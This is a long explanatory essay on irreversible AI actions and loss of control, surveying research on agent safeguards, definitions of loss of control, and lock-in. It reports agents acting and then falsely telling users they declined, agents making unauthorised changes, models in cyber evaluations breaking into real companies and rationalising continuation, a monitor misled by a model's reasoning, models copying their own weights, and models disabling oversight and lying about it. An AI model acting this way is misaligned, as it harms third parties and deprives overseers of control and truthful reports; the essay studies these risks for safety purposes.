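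Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) developed POLAR, a safeguard that checks whether an agent's action can be undone before the agent takes it. POLAR uses a hand-written list of which actions reverse which others to find a sequence of steps that would undo the action, and it scores each step from 0 to 1. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks the action if that score is below 0.8 or if it finds no sequence. Kang and colleagues tested it with six models in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, with 150 runs for each combination of model and business. The average reward for completing tasks rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations. It rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for four of the six models at the airline, but fell from 0.455 to 0.213 for one model at the shop. There POLAR mostly blocked returns and exchanges, which customers may well have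 wanted.

Even the gains at the airline may have little to do with reversibility. A version of POLAR that accepted only exact reversals found none among the airline's tools and blocked almost every change. Yet it raised one model's reward by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. The reward also does not measure how much harm POLAR prevented.

### Do agents hold back?

An agent that recognised irreversible actions would be more careful before taking them. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models from May 2026 or earlier on 263 pairs of tasks. In one task of each pair, the agent should act. In the other, a single change, such as a missing detail or a broken tool, means it should refuse or ask. A model scored only if it got both right, so one that always acted or always refused would score zero. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right.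 On average, models were right in 80.6% of the cases where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should not.

The models were hardly more careful when a mistake would change something, refusing in 63% of the tasks that involved a change and 62% of those that only asked for information. In 115 runs, or 2.6% of those where the agent should have held back, it acted and then told the user it had declined. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. When an agent falsely reports that it declined, the user also loses time in which they might still have repaired the damage.

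Agents make similar mistakes with email. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on tasks that included forwarding an email when two messages fitted the description. The models had instructions to ask for clarification when a request was ambiguous, but in 38.8% of the ambiguous tasks they made a change anyway. Across all tasks, 15.2% of runs included a change that the user had not authorised, and in half of those runs, outsiders could see the change.

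Labeling tools as destructive doesn't seem to help on its own. *CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) added notes to tool descriptions saying which tools were destructive, and found no measurable difference in any of eight models. A simulated user answered requests for permission, but of the 712 conversations that required a destructive action, no model completed more than 6 with permission for every such action. The paper did not test an explicit instruction to be careful, which some developers give. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) includes one that lets an agent edit files freely but requires it to ask before deleting branches or sending messages.

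The software around the agent could ask for permission instead, but it often doesn't. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied tools connected to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. They estimate that 90% of the destructive tools do not ask for confirmation, and 16 of the 25 open-source applications they examined did not ask by default either.

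### When looking removes an option

All these classifications treat reading as harmless, but opening an email can send its author a read receipt. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) tests whether models notice when reading has a drawback. In its 60 short stories, an agent can read some records and then travel back in time once to change the past, but whatever it has read stays true.

In one story, a troupe can dance only if someone loads a dragon's head onto a van, which happens three times in ten. The agent can go back and load the head itself, so success is certain if it chooses to. If it first looks at a photo taken after the van left, the photo has a 70% chance of showing the head still in the hall. If it does, the agent can no longer change this, so looking first reduces the chance of success from 100% to 30%.

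Five models played 20,520 rounds. In the stories where reading a certain record made a needed change impossible, DeepSeek Flash read that record in 4% of rounds, Claude Haiku 5.5 in 28%, GPT-6 Luna in 39%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 56% and the older GPT-4o-mini in 72%. Haiku, Luna and Sonnet played almost perfectly when reading did no harm, and after reading a harmful record they generally recognised that the change they needed would fail. They understood the rule but did not apply it in time. A reminder under every record that reading it could make some changes impossible reduced the rate to 3% for Haiku, 6% for Luna and 1% for Sonnet. Nothing helped GPT-4o-mini. Zhang's stories are artificial and state the rule openly, which real tasks rarely do, so the rates are weak evidence of how often agents make this mistake at work.

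### Many small risks

Even an agent that classified every action correctly could cause a situation that nobody can recover from. If each of *N* actions has a probability *p* of causing an irreversible loss, and the actions are independent, the probability of at least one loss is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

With a risk of one in a million per action, this gives:

| Number of actions | Chance of at least one irreversible loss |
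|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

If a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, they take a million in 100 days. To keep the total risk over that period at 1%, the company would have to reduce the risk per action to about one in a hundred million.

Independence is a strong assumption, because copies of the same model share the same flaws and so tend to fail together. At one extreme, there is a one-in-a-million chance that a flaw makes every action fail at once, and the loss would then be enormous. At the other extreme, exactly one action in every million fails, and a loss is certain. The average risk per action is the same in both cases. People may also learn from early failures and lower the risk of later actions.

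The formula also leaves out losses that no single action causes. Suppose one agent deletes old backups to save space, and another clears the main disk because backups exist. The data would survive either action alone, but together they destroy it. To repair a chain of actions, people need to know which later decisions depended on an earlier mistake. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, the vast majority of systems offer no way to trace this.

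### Three kinds of authority

Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, use the same formula to argue that a low error rate per action does not make a whole system safe. Since nobody can prove that an AI system will always be right, they propose to withhold three kinds of authority from it:

- making decisions that are very costly to reverse, such as using military force or shutting down a power grid
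- directly controlling critical resources, such as weapons, large computing clusters or bank accounts
- expanding its own abilities, permissions or number of copies without outside approval.

The supporting argument is a "boundary stabilization theorem" about control mass. Control mass is the product of four quantities: the number of decisions someone makes per unit of time, their average impact, the number of processes they affect, and the share that take effect without any real possibility of outside reversal. Whoever has the largest control mass is in charge. The theorem states that if AI systems have neither of the first two kinds of authority, and their authority of the third kind grows no faster than a fixed rate, some human institution will always have more control mass than any AI system.

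For irreversible decisions, this conclusion only restates the first condition. If none of an AI system's irreversible decisions can take effect, its control mass over them is zero by definition. But the conclusion does not follow when all decisions are counted. Suppose a company's board makes one decision a day with an impact of 1,000, so its control mass is 1,000. An AI system makes 100 unreviewed decisions a day, each with an impact of 1, so its control mass is 100. If, each month, staff add 100 such decisions to its daily workload, its control mass reaches 1,100 after ten months and exceeds the board's, although the system has none of the three kinds of authority.

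Shu and Wei's own first proposition predicts this kind of growth, with the rate of AI decisions rising in every period as long as AI systems have enough computing power and are cheap to deploy. The third condition does not prevent this growth, because it limits only how fast a system's authority to expand itself may grow. They avoid the problem in their proof by considering only areas that the conditions already reserve for people.

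The proposal can still be a sensible design rule without the theorem. It resembles the procedures for nuclear weapons, where no single person can both order and carry out a launch. But it requires people to recognise irreversible decisions in advance, and Waghmare and Sufi's review shows how much such judgments can differ even for ordinary software tools. The people giving approval also need real control, and Shu and Wei warn that they may not have it when they approve an AI system's decisions under time pressure.

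### Reversible steps that create dependence

The three limits also allow AI systems to take over any number of reversible tasks. Shu and Wei describe how an organisation might first let an AI system make recommendations, then carry out low-risk tasks, then use more tools and handle exceptions. Each step saves money, and managers can cancel it. Meanwhile the organisation redesigns its other software around the system and loses staff and skills, like the hospital that handed over its rota, billing and triage.

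Suppose an office receives ten kinds of email and has one clerk for each. Every year it hands one kind to an AI agent, and it lets its staff shrink to two by not replacing clerks who retire. After ten years, the office can take back any one or two kinds by changing a setting, but it still depends on the agent for the rest. If it discovers a fault in the model that answers all ten, it will need ten clerks but have only two.

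In Shu and Wei's equations, this dependence grows with use and never declines, even if the organisation stops using the system. That assumption is too pessimistic for a single office, which can hire people who do such work elsewhere, but it is more plausible if every office has made the same change and few trained clerks remain. Writers on gradual disempowerment extend this problem to society as a whole. If training new clerks takes six months and the office would go bankrupt after one month of unanswered email, the office cannot recover, even though it could change every setting back within a minute.

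## What could put AI systems beyond correction?

An office that cannot manage without its AI agent can still switch the agent off, even if the office goes bankrupt as a result. AI systems could also be beyond correction if switching them off no longer worked. Researchers and regulators call this loss of control, but their definitions differ on whether the loss has to be permanent. If people can regain control, even after a catastrophe, they have not passed the point of no return for permanent loss of control.

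### Must a loss of control be permanent?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which nobody controls one or more AI systems any longer, and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". Loss of control can therefore be temporary. The 2025 edition was less clear because it referred to "no clear path to regaining control", which could describe either a temporary or a permanent loss. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still uses that wording.

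The European Union's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose AI to comply with the EU's AI Act. It describes loss of control as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", without specifying how long the loss lasts. Read literally, this covers incidents that have already happened. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, give the example of a coding system that wiped a company's production database despite instructions to change nothing. They think the code means something larger, because it lists loss of control as a systemic risk, and a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* supports this reading, since one of its recitals refers readers in doubt to the AI Act's definition of systemic risk.

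Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, bases a plan for emergencies on the two halves of the 2026 definition. If regaining control is extremely costly, people need a plan to contain the system, remove the threat and rebuild. If it is impossible, no such plan will help, and people can only prevent the situation from arising. Gruetzemacher adds that an impossible case need not end in extinction, since people might live on in a world they can no longer change. Better security can also turn an impossible recovery into an extremely costly one. The point of no return therefore depends on what people have prepared, just as it depended on the strength of the net in Davis's example of the falling ball.

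### Apollo's three degrees

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works to find out what researchers mean by loss of control. They found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions. Twelve were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They plotted these twelve by severity, which is how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, which is how hard it is to interrupt the harm.

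They used the estimated damage in dollars for both axes and converted it to a score on a logarithmic scale:

score = 100 × log₁₀(damage) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

Damage of $1 scores 0 and damage of $550 trillion scores 100. They then divided the graph into three degrees of loss of control:

| Degree | Meaning | Position on the scale | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm, easy to contain | Below 62 ($1.4 billion) | 0 |
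| Bounded | Great damage, difficult but possible to contain | Between the two limits | 8 |
| Strict | Maximal and permanent harm, such as human extinction | About 100 | 4 |

The lower limit comes from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national event if it cost at least $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted this figure for inflation. Because the least costly of the twelve scenarios would cost about $30 billion, they concluded that researchers do not usually mean incidents like the wiped database.

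Economic damage is a poor measure of persistence. Stix and colleagues point out that longer blackouts, recessions and banking crises cost more, but a brief event can also be expensive if it is violent. A war that cost $1 trillion in a month would score 81 for both severity and persistence, and so would a fault that cost $10 billion a year for a century. Each of the twelve scenarios gets the same score for severity as for persistence, so they all lie on a diagonal line and the graph doesn't show how the two qualities differ. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is imperfect and invite others to improve it.

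The need for a price also affected which scenarios they included. Extinction is easy to price, but they left out the gradual disempowerment of humanity as too uncertain. A permanent loss of control that people survive in reasonable comfort does not clearly fit any of the three degrees. It is not bounded, because nobody can end it, and it is not maximally severe. Yet it would be as final as extinction for anyone who wanted to change course.

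Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) introduces the idea of a state of vulnerability, in which at least one highly advanced AI system has, or could get for itself, enough abilities, resources and permissions for a single trigger to cause a bounded or strict loss of control. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, and until something sets it off, the loss of control is "suspended". Society could enter this state because people give AI systems more access, because the systems extend their own access, or both.

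A state of vulnerability resembles what Heitzig and colleagues call a backwater, where a system stays acceptable only under constant management. It is not yet past the point of no return, because people can still take permissions away from the AI systems. Apollo Research considers it very unlikely that a vulnerable society would stay lucky forever, since every change in the systems or their uses is another chance for something to go wrong. This is true if the risk stays about the same, because small risks add up. But if the risk starts at 1% a year and halves every year, the total never reaches 2%. So the argument depends on safety improving too slowly to keep the total risk low, which is plausible but not certain.

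### Who loses control, and of what?

Most definitions concern control over AI systems. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from what people want to achieve, and defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Goals that would come about anyway, such as the sun rising, don't count. To have control, a person or group must be able to choose goals and change them later. They also need a working cycle of observing, deciding and acting, and enough capacity to deal with obstacles. The people and systems that do the work must pursue goals that fit the overall one.

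Control in this sense always belongs to someone and applies at a particular level. A clerk may lose control of the order in which emails get answered while the manager still controls the office. People can also lose control without any AI system gaining it. Chin and colleagues give the example of a court swamped with AI-generated fake evidence. The judges may become unable to reach reliable verdicts, although no AI system is deciding cases or trying to. Switching off any one system would not help much, because the fake evidence is already in the files and other systems can produce more.

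Chin and colleagues accept that, on their definition, people have been losing control of things for a long time. A government that fails to reduce unemployment, for example, has lost some control. To identify a point of no return, the definition would also need to cover how long the loss lasts and whether anyone can reverse it. But it does show that keeping AI systems obedient is not enough to prevent a loss of control, and that "humanity" may keep control of something even when most individuals have lost it.

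The proposed technical thresholds concern a narrower loss, in which no one can correct AI systems any longer. Several incidents in 2026 give some idea of how far current systems are from that point.

### Anthropic's incidents in 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The company found a fourth case in August.

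All four happened in exercises where a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to its instructions, the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open.

| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, in four separate runs, and obtained passwords and several hundred rows of data |
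| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database |
| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task |

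In July, Anthropic considered the first three cases closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, since the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew this judgment in September, after its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 at various points in the run and edited the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had pursued their task recklessly. In a simulated copy of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

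These incidents were deviations by Apollo's standard. Anthropic found no coordination between models, no attempt to hide what they had done and no goal beyond the exercise. The company stopped all its cybersecurity tests the day it saw the first suspicious records, and no model resisted. The models had been told to attack something and ran without the safeguards of the released versions, so the incidents are weak evidence about how Claude behaves in ordinary use.

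They are stronger evidence about barriers. Anthropic and the partner that built the tests both wrongly believed the models had no internet access, and a state of vulnerability depends on the access that systems actually have. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers had deliberately given it access, so the configuration error was not the only problem.

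### Copies beyond recall

A developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, after a leak, or after the model copies them to an outside machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions at least one laboratory study in which a model, given the opportunity, copied what it had been told were its own code and weights to new servers. No model copied its own weights to an outside machine in the three incidents that Anthropic described in July.

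A copy of an AI system on a disk does nothing until someone or something runs it, and running a large model takes powerful hardware. People could still find and shut down that hardware, or protect the targets that a hostile copy might attack. The online essay *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that if defenders could stop a superintelligent system whenever it tried to do harm, even openly available AI would no longer threaten human existence. The title describes building such a defence as difficult, and nobody has shown otherwise.

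When developers publish an open-weight model, they can no longer recall it, because other people hold copies. People then have to depend on other forms of correction. So far, they have not lost control of AI systems as a result of these releases.

### Systems that sustain and spread themselves

Researchers use the term autonomous replication for an AI system finding and paying for its own computing power and starting new copies of itself. A system that could do this would be harder to stop than a leaked model file. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o did well at obtaining computing power but had varied results on other necessary tasks. Models could not reliably pass the identity checks of companies that rent out computers.

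These models are now old. Mythos 5 also failed to get money during its incident, but it registered an account and published its package without any. According to the report, published in February 2026, agents still failed reliably on longer tasks. But the runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so the length of a task is no longer much of an obstacle. It would still be much harder for a model to keep copies of itself running for months while people try to remove them than to publish a file.

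Recovery depends on how fast people remove copies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the number of copies grows by half each day and defenders then remove a fixed share. If they remove 30%, the number is multiplied by 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05 each day and doubles about every two weeks. If they remove 40%, it is multiplied by 0.9, and a thousand copies shrink to less than one in 66 days. The number falls only if defenders remove more than a third each day, so a small improvement in either spreading or removal can decide the outcome. Defenders also have to find the last copy. Gruetzemacher warns that if they reopen the networks while dormant copies remain, the spread may start again.

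Even a system that spread faster than people could remove it would need physical support. Gruetzemacher lists five things it would depend on: data centres, networks, robots, factories, and the generation and distribution of power. To operate worldwide, it would need all five, though some of them might be enough for it to survive in one region. A hostile system would need human cooperation for as long as people operate the power stations and replace broken chips.

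### AI research that people cannot check in time

AI systems already help to develop their successors. If they did most of this work faster than people could check it, a fault in one generation could pass into the next before anyone found it. A company can still recover from a backlog of unchecked work by stopping to let the checkers catch up, or by going back to an earlier model that people understood better. Recovery becomes much harder if the tools for checking also came from unchecked research, because then people have nothing they can trust to start from.

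Anthropic's search for further incidents shows how much checking already depends on AI. The company widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, mostly records of tests and training. An initial scan selected 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. At one minute per transcript, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need 77 years to read the selected transcripts and about 4,000 years to read them all. But an AI reviewer can make the same mistake as the system it reviews. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the three main incidents, one type would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it concluded from the model's written reasoning that the surroundings were simulated. Another type, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour.

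This is evidence of dependence, not of a threshold already crossed. The search found the four incidents again and no others of similar severity. People could also have read any transcript they chose, though not all of them.

### Systems that can prevent their own shutdown

A system could survive a shutdown order by ignoring it, disabling the controls or stopping people from using them. In one experiment cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about it. The instruction strongly encouraged this, and the report adds that models that behave this way in laboratories usually fail in basic ways or get caught. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise treats such findings as evidence about component abilities rather than evidence that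 current systems could cause a full loss of control.

Cutting the power stops even software that ignores every command. To prevent its shutdown permanently, a system would need something outside its own machines, such as other computers, weapons or people willing to protect it. In a scenario that Stix and colleagues classify as bounded, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure. People eventually take the affected systems offline, but the AI resists removal, and recovery is slow.

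Gruetzemacher recommends equipping energy infrastructure with physical shutdown controls that only people can operate, and using hardware that prevents autonomous machines from acting without cryptographic authorisation. These measures would let people intervene even if an AI system defeated all software controls. They would not help if people had become unwilling to use them, as in Kokotajlo's story of an economy that has become too profitable to interrupt.

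### Control of infrastructure or force

Shutting down an AI system that runs a power grid may cause a blackout, even if the system does not resist. A hostile system that controls armed drones can threaten the people trying to shut it down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* therefore stresses how critical a system's surroundings are, and what access and permissions it has. It also warns that a few models now support applications in health care, finance and other fields, so one fault could affect all of them at once.

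The Claude models in the 2026 incidents reached company databases but not power stations or weapons. However, developers and governments have strong incentives to let AI systems do more, and Stix and colleagues expect AI to take on more military and sensitive government work. If that happens, people can keep the option of shutting these systems down by maintaining manual controls, stocks of food and medicine, and spare power capacity. Gruetzemacher argues that such preparations also make officials more likely to order a shutdown in time, because they will know that the population can survive it.

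Gruetzemacher's measures against a hostile AI become more drastic as the danger grows. They begin with closer monitoring and isolating particular machines, then move to shutting down networks and data centres. In the most extreme case, governments would shut down power and production and accept catastrophic damage to prevent something worse.

### What the last resorts would cost

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, examines three such measures. Each could in principle have a worldwide effect, and the United States might be able to carry it out alone and at short notice.

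| Option | Intended effect | Main costs and dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space | Electromagnetic pulses damage the electronics and power supply that the AI needs | Massive damage to power grids and communications, and possible nuclear retaliation |
| Global internet shutdown | Copies can no longer spread or coordinate | Severe disruption of finance, industry, public safety, traffic control and the military |
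| Specialised AI tools | Programs take computing power away from the rogue AI, or find and delete it | The tools might themselves get out of control or have unintended effects |

Each explosion would produce a strong enough pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. A windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field inside to a tenth of its strength outside, and data centres may be among the better protected buildings. The power grid, on which hospitals and water supplies depend, is more exposed. To other nuclear powers, the explosions would look exactly like a first strike. If the AI survived, people would have to fight it without much of their own computing and communications.

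The internet has no central switch. Vermeer considers the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses a more tractable target than the physical connections, because twelve organisations run its root and nine of them are headquartered in the United States. But the directory exists for people's convenience, and losing it might not hinder a capable AI much. Cutting the physical connections would involve more than a thousand exchange points, hundreds of undersea cables and many private links. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would have to coordinate its removal without the internet.

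AI tools would be more precise than either of these measures, but they are still speculative. Vermeer concludes that existing technical means are unlikely to be reliable against a rogue AI that has spread around the world, so preventing that spread is the top priority. Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a group of data centres, but expects them to work better whenever people know where the AI is. The conclusion therefore applies to cases where the AI has already spread and no one has prepared for it.

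### Would people keep a working off-switch?

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some experts consider a catastrophic loss of control implausible, arguing either that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. AI has advanced so quickly that it would be unwise to rely on the first argument, but sceptics can make a good case without assuming that AI will stay weak.

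However intelligent a system is, it runs on machines that need electricity, cooling and spare parts, and people provide all of these. It would have to keep these supplies coming while it acted against the people who provide them. It would also have to succeed at a long series of steps. If there were ten, each with an 80% chance of success, the plan would work about 11% of the time, and a failure at any step might alert people. Some defences also rest on physical and mathematical limits that no amount of intelligence can remove, and Gruetzemacher cites work by Vermeer and Heitzenrater at RAND, who propose to build security on them. Against such defences, a superintelligent system would have to use approaches with a high risk of failure or discovery, such as persuading people to help it.

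This is a strong case as long as AI systems run in a limited number of known data centres. Cutting the power to a building is far less drastic than anything in Vermeer's table. The calculation about ten steps is less reassuring, because if a system, or many systems, could make twenty independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 90%. The sceptics' case therefore depends on people noticing failed attempts and closing the gaps after each one. In the Anthropic incidents, the two affected organisations that the company initially managed to reach had not detected the intrusions.

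The argument from physical dependence also weakens as people depend more on AI. Each side could then cut the other off, and the result would depend on who could hold out longer. If a hostile system had spread around the world but still needed people to run the power stations, people could stop it by shutting the stations down, though they would suffer terribly. If the system also controlled enough robots to run and repair the stations, people would no longer have that option.

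## Can the future be fixed while people could still change it?

People who could turn off an AI system may never choose to. Some writers therefore distinguish a soft point of no return, when people no longer want to turn AI systems off, from a hard one, when they no longer can. People might not want to because the economy, the armed forces or their own romantic lives depend on AI. These writers expect the soft point to come first and think it would be about as difficult to reverse.

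*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how a society might gradually surrender authority to AI. Companies that let AI systems make decisions overtake those that wait for human managers, so the others follow. Business then moves so fast that companies need more AI to keep up. Eventually nobody can remove AI from essential infrastructure and markets without risking a collapse, and people have lost the skills they would need to take over. A government that removed AI from its armed forces would endanger the country's security. Nobody in this scenario sets out to surrender authority, and each step makes sense to whoever takes it.

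Critics object that political will comes and goes. No government may want to ban advanced AI this year, but the leader of a nuclear power could change their mind, or mass unemployment could bring a party hostile to AI into office. It seems odd to speak of a point of no return for something that fluctuates. Defenders of the distinction reply that they mean a permanent loss of will, which could happen if institutions became so captive that no independent will to govern remained.

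A captured government and an uninterested one both do nothing, so it would be hard to tell them apart from outside. But the defenders' argument doesn't require complete capture. Suppose AI systems will reach the hard point in five years, and the next government willing to act will take office in six. A temporary lapse in political will would then last long enough to make the loss of control permanent. One critic conceded that elections might come too slowly, since four years is a very long time in AI.

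### Lock-in and persistent path-dependence

Lock-in is a broader idea that covers any lasting feature of the future, whether or not AI systems resist shutdown. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman consider a feature locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill for the research organisation Forethought, calls this the best definition available. The feature doesn't have to stay constant. For example, if either the United States or China came to dominate the world after building superintelligent AI, its system of government might change many times, but which country had become dominant could still matter for the distant future.

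MacAskill nevertheless finds "lock-in" an awkward term, because it suggests a trap that nobody can escape. In some of the futures that worry him most, powerful people shape society in a certain way and keep it that way indefinitely, even though they could change it. The definition by uncertainty allows for such cases, but it has no sharp boundary, since "notable" is a matter of degree. MacAskill therefore prefers the term "persistent path-dependence". An effect is persistently path-dependent if it could easily have failed to occur, will probably last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably changes how good the far future is likely to be.

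The first of these conditions matters for points of no return. When astronomers established that asteroid 2024 YR4 would miss the Moon, uncertainty about its path fell sharply. Read literally, the definition based on uncertainty would count this as a lock-in, even though the asteroid's path had not changed and nobody had lost any influence over it. The case would not count as path-dependence, because the asteroid would have followed the same path however human history had gone.

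MacAskill's rulers could still change their society but don't want to, so it can be past the point of no return for everyone else. Similarly, when a driver has room to brake but never looks up from the phone, it may well be too late for a passenger who can't reach the pedal.

### How rulers could make their values last

Death, unreliable successors and rebellion have limited every ruler so far. MacAskill argues that AGI could remove these limits, and begins with institutions that AI enforces. Suppose one government dominates the world and wants its constitution to last forever. It could train an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it, then build police and military robots that obey the constitution and refer disputes to this AGI. It could store copies of the AGI's weights in several places so that no single accident destroys them all. As the working systems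 learn and change, officials could reload the original from time to time to check that the newer versions still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to explain what they meant by the US Constitution. Two rival countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could verify what the other's AI systems would do.

Rulers might also stop dying. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind in the 1950s, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Rulers who did die could design their successors. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and a dictator who had designed a population to approve of the regime would not need to watch that population.

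This could happen without a dictator too. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science usually advances because older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If morality advances in the same way, a generation that could pass on its views exactly would end moral progress. People might also modify their own minds. A zealot could choose never to doubt again, and social pressure might lead many others to make their own belief in popular opinions unshakeable.

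Other developments would remove common causes of upheaval. Better forecasts would help rulers avoid mistakes, and a society that had already invented nearly everything would face few shocks from new technology. A world government would have no foreign rivals. A world dictator might still step down or reflect on what is right, but MacAskill considers this unlikely, because nobody could make the dictator listen to opposing arguments. Even without a world government, borders could stop changing if defence became much easier than attack. In space, for example, the first settlers of a star system might be able to hold it indefinitely.

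Rulers would not need all this technology at the start. MacAskill imagines the leaders of a world government who can secure their power for only ten years. They use those years to secure another twenty, and those twenty to secure another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and concludes that the point of no return could come well before anyone can build an institution that lasts forever.

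The chance of success depends on the risk in each period. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first period lasts 10 years, each later period is twice as long as the one before, and the leaders have a 10% chance of losing power in each. They then have a 35% chance of surviving the first ten periods, which total 10,230 years. If the risk instead starts at 10% and halves each period, they have about an 81% chance of staying in power forever.

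The doubling is the doubtful part. MacAskill gives many examples of rulers who tried to entrench their values, such as Pope Innocent III, whose crusade against the Cathars of southern France killed about 200,000 people. Catharism had disappeared by 1350, but the Church could not prevent the Reformation in the sixteenth century. These examples are good evidence that powerful people will try to keep their power, but much weaker evidence that success in one period makes success in the next more likely.

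### What would it mean for a third of the variance to disappear?

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or disempowerment by AI. Variance measures how widely the possible values spread around their average. Suppose the long-run future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal chances. The variance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 100² = 2,500. If events this century changed the chance of the good outcome to either 79% or 21%, the variance would fall by about a third, to 0.79 × 0.21 × 100², or about 1,660.

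But the expected fall would be the same if there were a one in three chance that events would settle everything and a two in three chance that they would settle nothing. People in 2100 would then have a one in three chance of being unable to change anything, whereas after a certain fall of one third they could still win or lose a great deal. MacAskill's figure is compatible with both cases, and he offers it as a personal view, without a calculation, so we can't infer much from it about how likely a point of no return is.

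### Gradual disempowerment

MacAskill's rulers want to keep their power, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people might lose power without anyone trying to take it. According to the paper, economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present for two reasons. People influence them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human work and thought, so they cannot neglect people altogether. Every modern society has had this dependence, so its influence is easy to underestimate.

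In the economy, AI systems would first replace workers and then the managers who make decisions. People without wages can no longer withhold their work, and they have less to spend, so companies have less reason to produce what they want. A company that kept people in charge on principle would lose business to competitors that did not.

Culture would change in a similar way. A custom that led its followers to starve used to die out with them, so cultures stayed within limits that kept people alive and productive. AI systems could create and spread ideas even if the people who followed those ideas died. They could also become very good at exploiting psychological weaknesses to hold people's attention.

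States need citizens to pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices, which gives citizens some power over their governments. A state that could get all this from AI would have less reason to listen to them, and AI could help its police contain a revolt. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Kulveit's co-author David Duvenaud describes citizens whose only income is a payment from the state. They can get ahead only by persuading the government to pay their group more, so many become full-time activists. The resources that support them could instead run perhaps millions of virtual beings that seem more sympathetic, and supporting "legacy" humans may start to look irresponsible.

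Each of these losses makes the others harder to reverse. People with less money have less political influence, governments that need them less pass laws that favour AI-run companies, and a culture produced mostly by AI systems makes the change seem normal. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests an earlier stage, in which people working alone compete with human-AI teams rather than with autonomous AI. If these teams are more efficient but their work reflects values that people working alone would not have chosen, important work could drift away from human values while people are still doing part of it.

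Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be well off but have little influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure even their basic needs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people control 99% of all wealth and AI systems control 1%. If human wealth grows by 5% a year and AI wealth by 10%, AI systems will control half of all wealth after about 99 years. People would by then be more than 120 times as rich as at the start, and many of them might therefore see no reason to object.

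### Would everyone lose power?

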